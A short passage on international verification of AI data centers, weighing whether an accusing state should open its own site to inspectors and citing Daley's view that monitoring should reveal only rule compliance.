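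An accuser could make its request more credible by offering to open one of its own comparable data centers to visitors. Others might take the offer seriously because it would involve a sacrifice, and it would address the obvious complaint that the accuser has secret projects too. But the visitors might learn how the accuser organizes its most valuable computers. Daley thinks that monitoring systems should reveal only whether a site is following the rules, and that nobody yet knows whether such systems would work against a determined state.
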